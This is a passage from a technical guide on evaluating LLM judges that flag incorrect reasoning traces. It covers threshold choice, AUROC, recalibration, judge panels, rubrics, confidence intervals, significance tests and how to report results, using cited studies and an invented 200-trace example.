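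Whether a judge leans towards leniency or strictness can differ between judges of the same traces and between subjects for the same judge. Weir and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoning traces in chemical engineering, mathematics and programming, and asked it whether each trace led to a correct answer. Claude was lenient on mathematics and programming, but on chemical engineering it flagged 78% of the incorrect traces and 42% of the correct ones. Qwen3-235B judged the same chemical engineering traces and flagged 27% of the incorrect ones and 7% of the correct ones.

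A rough calculation suggests that these two judges differ mainly in where they cut. Suppose the error scores of each class follow a normal curve, and both curves have the same spread. One pair of rates then determines the whole ROC curve:

AUROC = Φ((z(R) − z(F)) / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x, and z is the inverse of Φ. Gulati and Wunder prove an equivalent formula for the features in their probe.

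| Judge and material | Recall | False-alarm rate | J | AUROC implied by normal curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at the limits given above, code feedback | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code feedback | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B, chemical engineering | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chemical engineering | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mathematics | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

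On code feedback, the lenient and strict judges could rank equally well, and the two chemical engineering judges could rank nearly equally well. Claude's verdicts on mathematics suggest that it ranks poorly there and also uses a lenient threshold. Real scores may not follow normal curves, and the judges' own scores would be much better evidence. But the calculation shows how much judges can differ in strictness because of their thresholds alone.

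Judges can be too strict in ordinary cases too. The three judges that Mittal and Arike tested on whole mathematical solutions flagged 40% to 55% of the unaltered ones. Leniency is common in these studies but not universal, so an evaluator has to measure both rates for each judge, prompt and subject. The newest judges in the code-feedback study date from 2025, so its figures are weak evidence about the models that developers use as judges in late 2026.

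### Telling the causes apart

Lopsided verdicts can come from a badly placed threshold, from scores too coarse for any threshold to work well, or from a judge that cannot tell correct reasoning from incorrect. The confusion matrix alone does not show which cause is responsible. Suppose another judge gives 0.9 to the nine traces that the invented judge scored 0.70, and 0.1 to all the others. At a threshold of 0.5 the two judges return identical verdicts, but only the first would improve with a different threshold.

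| Judge | AUROC | J at threshold 0.5 | Best J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge, six scores | 0.884 | 0.19 | 0.625 |
| Same verdicts, only two scores | 0.597 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Same score for every trace | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold is misplaced if calculating J at every threshold on labelled tuning traces gives a best J well above the current one. Some increase will appear by chance. With 40 incorrect and 160 correct traces, random scores would give a best J of about 0.11 on average, and above 0.22 in one sample out of twenty. The invented judge's best J of 0.625 is far above both figures.

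When J barely rises, the next things to check are how many distinct scores there are and how many runs are tied near the threshold the application needs. In *trajectory-judge*, each run received three verdicts, so the share of "faulty" verdicts could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. All three verdicts agreed on 357 of the 400 runs, so those runs scored either 0 or 1. No run could score between 0 (no objections) and 1/3 (one objection), so every threshold between those two scores would flag the same runs.

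Scores crowded near 0 and 1 can still distinguish finely between answers. For Qwen on GSM8K, 1,260 of the 1,319 token scores that Gulati and Wunder recorded were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. Yet the scores took 137 different values, and only two answers were tied at the cutoff for reviewing 5%. The useful thresholds lay inside the crowded ranges. A search over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and so on would miss them. It would change the verdict on at most 59 answers, which could make the choice of threshold seem unimportant. The search should try every score that occurs in the tuning data.

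They also checked whether a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens would make the scores too coarse. The limit changed AUROC by less than 0.0001 in all six cases, and at most 7 of 4,883 answers had neither a YES nor a NO token among the 20.

An AUROC close to 0.5 indicates that the judge does not separate faulty runs from clean ones. The 8-billion-parameter judge in *trajectory-judge* flagged 297 of 300 faulty runs and all 100 clean ones, which gives its verdicts an AUROC of 0.495. Its explanations were short, with only 15 distinct texts in 400 verdicts, yet in 222 of its 297 detections it named the step that contained the planted fault. Its output therefore contained some information about the fault, although its decisions to flag did not reflect it. A token score or a different prompt might still rank the runs usefully, but the study tested only one prompt with this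 model.

Higher recall can also hide a drop in the judge's ability to tell incorrect traces from correct ones. Weir and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to accept any trace that had settled on a final answer, so they hid the last quarter of each trace. On programming problems, the judge then flagged 19 of 41 incorrect traces instead of 5, but it also flagged 15 of 32 correct ones, where it had previously flagged none. These rates, 46% and 47%, are no better than chance.

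### Moving the threshold and recalibrating

Correcting a misplaced threshold only requires choosing a new one on labelled traces, using one of the rules described earlier. This adds no computation at run time. It also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it cannot fix a poor ranking. The new threshold works only while the scores and the mix of traces stay similar.

Gulati and Wunder ran into the second limit. They first set a threshold for each detector so that its precision on training answers equalled the judge's, but the precisions no longer matched on test answers. Llama's error rate, for example, was 10.7% on the GSM8K training problems and 17.8% on the test problems. They switched to reviewing a fixed number of the worst-scoring answers, which needs no threshold from the training data.

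Recalibration changes the scores instead of the threshold. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, on labelled traces:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5. Recalibration can multiply the log-odds by a and add b. If a is positive, the traces stay in the same order, so AUROC does not change, and verdicts at 0.5 change only if b differs from 0. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, fits only a. It can make the probabilities much more accurate, but a judge that calls too many traces correct at 0.5 will still do so.

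Even after perfect recalibration, the invented judge has a recall of 0.45 at a threshold of 0.5. Recalibration is useful because it turns the scores into probabilities, so a deployer can derive the threshold from how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

### Pooling several judges

Jain and colleagues tried to correct leniency with a minority veto, which marks feedback as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. This lowers the threshold on the share of judges that must reject the feedback from about half to 4/14. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

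Unreadable verdicts, which made up 9.7% of the data, also affected the veto less than the majority rule. The majority rule required eight votes for "valid", so every missing vote counted against the feedback. Its largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 14.8 percentage points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired most of the unreadable verdicts. The veto counts only explicit rejections, and its largest error after the repair was 2.8 points.

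As a detector, however, the panel of 14 with its veto does worse (J = 0.26) than its strictest member, Gemini 2.5 Pro, does alone (J = 0.37). The veto is better at what the researchers cared about, estimating what share of a model's feedback is valid, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel. If 7.5% of the feedback were invalid, the veto would reject about 6.5% of all items, while Gemini would reject 19%. But only about a third of the veto's rejections would be right, so the close match in totals is little evidence that it identifies the invalid items. The number of votes needed for a veto is also a threshold, and the researchers needed human labels to set it at four.

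The maximum error falls to 1.2 points when a regression uses labelled feedback from five models to estimate each judge's two rates. This makes the estimated share of valid feedback more accurate but doesn't change any individual verdict.

No voting rule recovers an error that all the judges miss. In *trajectory-judge*, a majority of three verdicts missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases none of the three verdicts was an objection. Flagging a run after a single objection raised recall for invented promises from 0.16 to 0.36. Laddha and colleagues tested majority voting in all ten three-judge panels that could be formed from their five best judges. The best panel had an accuracy of 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. They attribute the small gain to mistakes that strong judges share.

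### Checklists of known errors

If the ranking is poor, the judge needs better information or instructions. Weir and colleagues give it a rubric, a checklist of mistakes that models have made on similar problems. To build it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads incorrect traces alongside correct solutions, where they exist, and records each error pattern with a keyword and a way to check for it. This produced 234 to 296 items per subject. Given a new trace, the judge condenses it to the steps that led to the answer, picks the relevant keywords, and checks the items filed under them. If any item applies, the trace counts as incorrect.

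The published rates imply these counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its plain prompt and with the rubric.

| Subject | Incorrect flagged: plain | Incorrect flagged: rubric | Correct flagged: plain | Correct flagged: rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5 of 41 | 26 of 41 | 0 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Mathematics | 5 of 31 | 19 of 31 | 8 of 93 | 41 of 93 |
| Chemical engineering | 80 of 103 | 85 of 103 | 23 of 55 | 22 of 55 |

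The gain was largest in programming, where the judge caught 21 more incorrect traces and raised 9 more false alarms, and J rose from 0.12 to 0.35. In mathematics, it caught 14 more incorrect traces but raised 33 more false alarms, and J rose only from 0.08 to 0.17. Little changed in chemical engineering, where the plain judge was already strict.

Part of this gain may come only from a lower threshold. Flagging a trace when any one of many items applies makes a judge stricter whether or not the items are informative. Under the normal-curve assumption, the AUROC implied by the mathematics verdicts rises from 0.60 to 0.62, so a different threshold on the plain judge's scores might have done almost as well. For chemical engineering it rises from 0.75 to 0.80, but that rests on a difference of six traces. The plain judge raised no false alarms on programming, so its AUROC can't be estimated this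 way there. The experiment recorded only verdicts, so it can't test other thresholds, but a developer would do well to try a new one on the plain judge's token score before building a rubric.

The result also depends heavily on how the rubric is written and applied. Without the condensing step, the rubric judge flagged 39 of the 41 incorrect programming traces and 31 of the 32 correct ones. Asking the judge to confirm each rubric item before applying it was meant to remove false alarms, but in mathematics it then flagged 4 of 31 incorrect traces and 20 of 93 correct ones, which is worse than chance. When Qwen3-235B wrote and applied the rubric, balanced accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.67 on chemical engineering but fell from 0.63 to 0.54 on programming.

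A judge may also miss errors that its rubric lists. When Claude applied the rubrics to the traces they came from, it flagged 44% of the incorrect ones in programming, 43% in mathematics and 66% in chemical engineering. Weir and colleagues conclude that the classification step makes poor use of the rubric.

The stricter judge, the one with a rubric, was nevertheless more useful in training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics problems and received a reward whenever a small judge, Amazon Nova Lite, accepted its solution. The trained model solved 15.2% of the validation problems when the judge had the rubric and 10.5% when it did not, compared with 16.1% when the reward came from checking answers against a key. Each figure is the best result from many checkpoints on the same validation problems, so all three are somewhat too high.

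## Reporting the result and comparing judges

A recall of 0.70 means little to a reader who doesn't know how the traces got their labels, how many were incorrect or how the evaluator chose the threshold. A report on a judge should give at least:

- what counts as incorrect, where the labels came from and which traces the evaluator left out;
- the numbers of incorrect traces, correct traces and different problems;
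- the judge's model and prompt, and the kind of score;
- AUROC, with an interval;
- the threshold, the rule that chose it and the data used to choose it;
- the four cells of the confusion matrix;
- recall, false-alarm rate and precision, with intervals;
- precision at the share of incorrect traces expected in use.

The four cells should be the last thing to cut, because a reader can calculate every measure at the threshold from them.

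### Intervals for the 200 traces

The intervals here assume that the evaluator fixed the threshold of 0.20 before seeing these traces. They don't correct for the bias from tuning a threshold on the test set.

For a proportion p = k/n, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, recommend the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

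For recall, k is 28 and n is 40, which gives (0.748 ± 0.150) / 1.096, or 0.55 to 0.82.

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 28 of 40 | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.82 |
| False-alarm rate | 16 of 160 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Precision | 28 of 44 | 0.64 | 0.49 to 0.76 |

The simpler formula used earlier to plan the test set, a normal approximation, gives an interval of 0.56 to 0.84 for recall. It fails when a judge catches all 40 errors, because its interval has no width, whereas Wilson's runs from 0.91 to 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

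The interval for recall is calculated from only the 40 incorrect traces. If the evaluator added 1,440 correct traces and the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.10, the interval for that rate would narrow to between 0.09 and 0.12, but the interval for recall would still be 0.55 to 0.82.

AUROC depends on both classes. A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 needs only the AUROC, A, and the numbers of incorrect and correct traces, P and N:

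standard error = √([A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / PN)

Q₁ is the chance that two random incorrect traces both outrank one random correct trace, and Q₂ is the chance that one random incorrect trace outranks two random correct ones. The formula approximates them as A / (2 − A) and 2A² / (1 + A). For the invented judge, Q₁ is 0.791 and Q₂ is 0.829, and the three terms in the square brackets are 0.10, 0.42 and 7.67. Dividing their sum by 6,400 and taking the square root gives 0.036, so the AUROC of 0.884 has an interval from 0.81 to 0.95.

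The third term dominates. Divided by PN, it is roughly (Q₂ − A²) / P, so it shrinks only when the set has more incorrect traces. Ten times as many correct traces would reduce the standard error from 0.036 to 0.035, while ten times as many incorrect ones would reduce it to 0.014.

DeLong's method uses the scores themselves instead of approximating Q₁ and Q₂. It calculates the share of correct traces that each incorrect trace outranks, and the share of incorrect traces that outrank each correct one, with ties counting one half. It then divides the variance of the first set of shares by P and the variance of the second by N, and adds the results. The standard error is the square root of this sum. For the invented judge, the sum is 0.0323 / 40 + 0.0227 / 160, so the standard error is 0.031. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the two methods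 on forty sets of results and found close agreement. The largest differences were in two sets with only 8 and 16 positives.

Precision needs a second interval, because 0.49 to 0.76 applies only when 20% of traces are incorrect. At other prevalences, the odds that a flag is right depend on R / F, the recall divided by the false-alarm rate. An approximate 95% interval for this ratio comes from multiplying and dividing it by

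exp(1.96 × √((1 − R) / TP + (1 − F) / FP))

This factor is 1.66 here, so R / F is 7, with an interval from 4.2 to 11.6. If 5% of traces in use are incorrect, precision is 0.27, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.38. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 16 false alarms.

All of these formulas assume independent traces. A set of 40 incorrect traces from ten problems provides less information than 40 from different problems. Baygin and colleagues give a similar example with 700 data segments from ten people. A majority vote over the classifier's predictions for each person's segments was right for seven of the ten people, an accuracy of 0.70 with an interval from 0.35 to 0.93. With 700 independent cases and the same accuracy, the interval would be 0.67 to 0.73.

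### Two judges that swap places

Suppose a second judge scores the same 200 traces but uses only two values, high and low. It gives the high score to 24 incorrect and 4 correct traces, and the low score to the rest.

| Measure | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.788 |
| Recall at false-alarm rate 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Recall at false-alarm rate 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Recall at false-alarm rate 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.69 |

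(The second judge reaches the two higher false-alarm rates by flagging a random part of its low-scoring traces.)

The first judge has the higher AUROC because it also ranks the traces that the second judge doesn't distinguish. But a deployer who can accept only four false alarms should choose the second judge. Gulati and Wunder tested a judge and an activation probe on Qwen's GSM8K answers, and which one did better similarly depended on the measure, although their difference in AUROC was within the margin of error.

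Comparing recall when each judge has its own threshold can be misleading. At a threshold of 0.20, the first judge has a recall of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the second, but it raises 16 false alarms while the second raises 4. An evaluator should compare recall at the same false-alarm rate or the same review budget. With a budget of 28 reviews, the second judge finds 24 errors and the first finds 20.7 on average.

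To compare two judges under a limit on false alarms, the evaluator should set both thresholds on the tuning traces and report each judge's false-alarm rate on the test traces. If those rates differ much, the judges are not being compared at an equal false-alarm rate.

The evaluator should also decide in advance which part of the ROC curve matters. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) compared a neurological scale with a blood protein for predicting how 141 patients would fare after a brain haemorrhage. The test had to give few false alarms, so the relevant range was specificity between 90% and 100%. There the partial areas were almost equal, at 3.1% and 3.0% out of a possible 10%. With sensitivity between 90% and 100%, they were 4.3% and 1.4%, a difference that was statistically significant but did not matter for this use.

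The interval for recall (sensitivity) also depends on whether the evaluator fixes the threshold or the specificity. At one fixed threshold on the neurological scale, the interval was 26% to 54% for sensitivity and 89% to 99% for specificity. With specificity fixed at 90%, the interval for sensitivity was 33% to 69%. Robin and colleagues warn against reporting only the sensitivity interval at a fixed threshold, because specificity is uncertain too.

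### Whether the difference is due to chance

With four false alarms each, the two hypothetical judges detect 18 and 24 of the 40 incorrect traces. Their separate Wilson intervals for recall, 0.31 to 0.60 and 0.45 to 0.74, overlap widely. This overlap does not settle whether the judges differ in recall, because both scored the same traces, and a sample with unusually easy errors would raise recall for both.

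A comparison of two judges depends on how often only one of them catches an error. McNemar's test uses only the traces on which the judges disagree, and its p-value is the probability that a fair coin would split those traces at least as unevenly as the judges did.

| Errors caught by both | Only by the first judge | Only by the second judge | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 8 | 14 | 0.29 |

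In both rows, the first judge has a recall of 0.45 and the second has a recall of 0.60. Only the first row is fairly good evidence that the second judge catches more errors at this operating point.

A paired bootstrap extends this idea to AUROC, average precision and recall at a fixed budget:

1. Draw problems at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set, and include every trace for each problem drawn.
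2. Calculate the measure for both judges on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

For recall at a fixed budget or false-alarm rate, the evaluator also finds each judge's cutoff again in step 2. When every problem has one trace, the evaluator can draw incorrect and correct traces separately, so that each sample still has 40 incorrect and 160 correct traces.

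At a 5% review budget on Qwen's GSM8K answers, the separate Wilson intervals for recall would be 0.31 to 0.50 for the probe and 0.23 to 0.40 for the judge. Gulati and Wunder's paired bootstrap implies that the interval for the difference in recall is about 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes zero.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions and cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical LLM evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

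The bootstrap gives no useful interval when a judge makes no mistakes of one kind, because every new sample also contains no such mistakes. *trajectory-judge* therefore uses the Clopper–Pearson method for the judge that raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs.

For a difference in AUROC, DeLong's test is faster. As *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains, it divides the difference by an estimate of its standard error. That estimate has to allow for the overlap between the judges. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference as

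variance of first AUROC + variance of second AUROC − 2 × covariance

Suppose the second judge catches the 18 errors that the first scored at least 0.40, plus six of the ten it scored 0.20, and raises the same four false alarms. The first judge's AUROC is then 0.096 higher, with a standard error of 0.032 and an interval from 0.03 to 0.16. Leaving out the covariance would raise the standard error to 0.050, and the interval would just include zero. *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods*, a study of gene-expression data, omits the covariance when comparing methods, which is appropriate only for independent samples.

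Given this overlap, chance would not easily explain either difference. The first judge ranks the traces better overall, but the second catches more errors when false alarms have to be rare.

DeLong's test assumes that both judges were fixed before testing and that the test cases are independent, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* points out. When there are several traces per problem, bootstrapping over problems is the better choice.

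Averaging several runs of each judge can make a comparison more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the first, so it isn't a substitute for collecting more incorrect traces.

Testing many prompts makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. If ten independent comparisons involve no real differences, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is about 40%. The evaluator should report how many prompts they tried and confirm the best one's result on new traces.

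### Recovering the counts from a published table

A reader can often reconstruct the confusion matrix from rounded figures. Suppose a paper reports 40 incorrect traces, 160 correct ones, a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.64:

- Hits: 0.70 × 40 = 28.
- Flags: 28 / 0.64 = 43.75. A precision that rounds to 0.64 lies between 0.635 and 0.645, so the number of flags lies between 43.4 and 44.1 and must be 44.
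- False alarms: 44 − 28 = 16.
- False-alarm rate: 16 / 160 = 0.10.

The accuracy must then be (28 + 144) / 200, or 0.86. If the paper gives 0.90, at least one figure is wrong or comes from a different set of traces.

With larger classes, several counts can round to the same figure. For 400 incorrect traces, a recall of 0.70 could mean 278 to 282 hits. Fazekas and Kovács try every pair of true-positive and true-negative counts and keep those that match all the published figures after rounding (*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, 2023). Their Python package, *mlscorecheck* (2023), automates the search.

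If no pair matches, either the figures or the assumptions about the experiment are wrong. For example, the paper may have averaged its scores over cross-validation folds, and an average need not match any single confusion matrix. Fazekas and Kovács had earlier used a similar check on more than 100 papers about finding blood vessels in retinal images. They concluded that most of these papers ranked methods by figures that were not comparable, even though the test images were the same.

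Accuracy can also reveal a missing prevalence:

prevalence = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − recall)

With a specificity of 0.90, an accuracy of 0.86 and a recall of 0.70, this gives 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20. Because each figure is rounded to two decimals, the true value could be from 0.15 to 0.25.

### Signs of trouble

Some omissions make a published result hard to trust:

- **No prevalence.** A precision of 0.64 could come from a good judge on a set with few errors or a poor one on a set with many.
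- **A threshold tuned on the test set.** The reported recall, precision or F1 is probably too high, especially with few incorrect traces.
- **An undeclared positive class.** A reader can't interpret precision, recall or F1 without knowing which class they describe.
- **F1 without precision and recall.** In the invented set, a judge that catches all 40 errors with 40 false alarms has an F1 of 0.67. So does one that catches 20 errors with none.

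### A specimen report

For the invented set, with one trace per problem and a judge that states a probability of error, a complete report fits in one paragraph:

> The test set contains 200 traces, one per problem, with no exclusions. Matching final answers against a key gave 40 incorrect traces (the positive class) and 160 correct ones. The judge stated a probability that each trace was incorrect, and its AUROC was 0.88 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.95). The threshold of 0.20 was the lowest that kept the false-alarm rate at or below 0.10 on a tuning set of different problems. At this threshold, the judge flagged 28 incorrect and 16 correct traces and passed 12 incorrect and 144 correct ones. Recall was 0.70 (0.55 to 0.82), the false-alarm rate was 0.10 (0.06 to 0.16), and precision was 0.64 (0.49 to 0.76) at the test set's prevalence of 0.20. If 5% of traces in use are incorrect and the judge's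 recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, precision will be about 0.27 (0.18 to 0.38).
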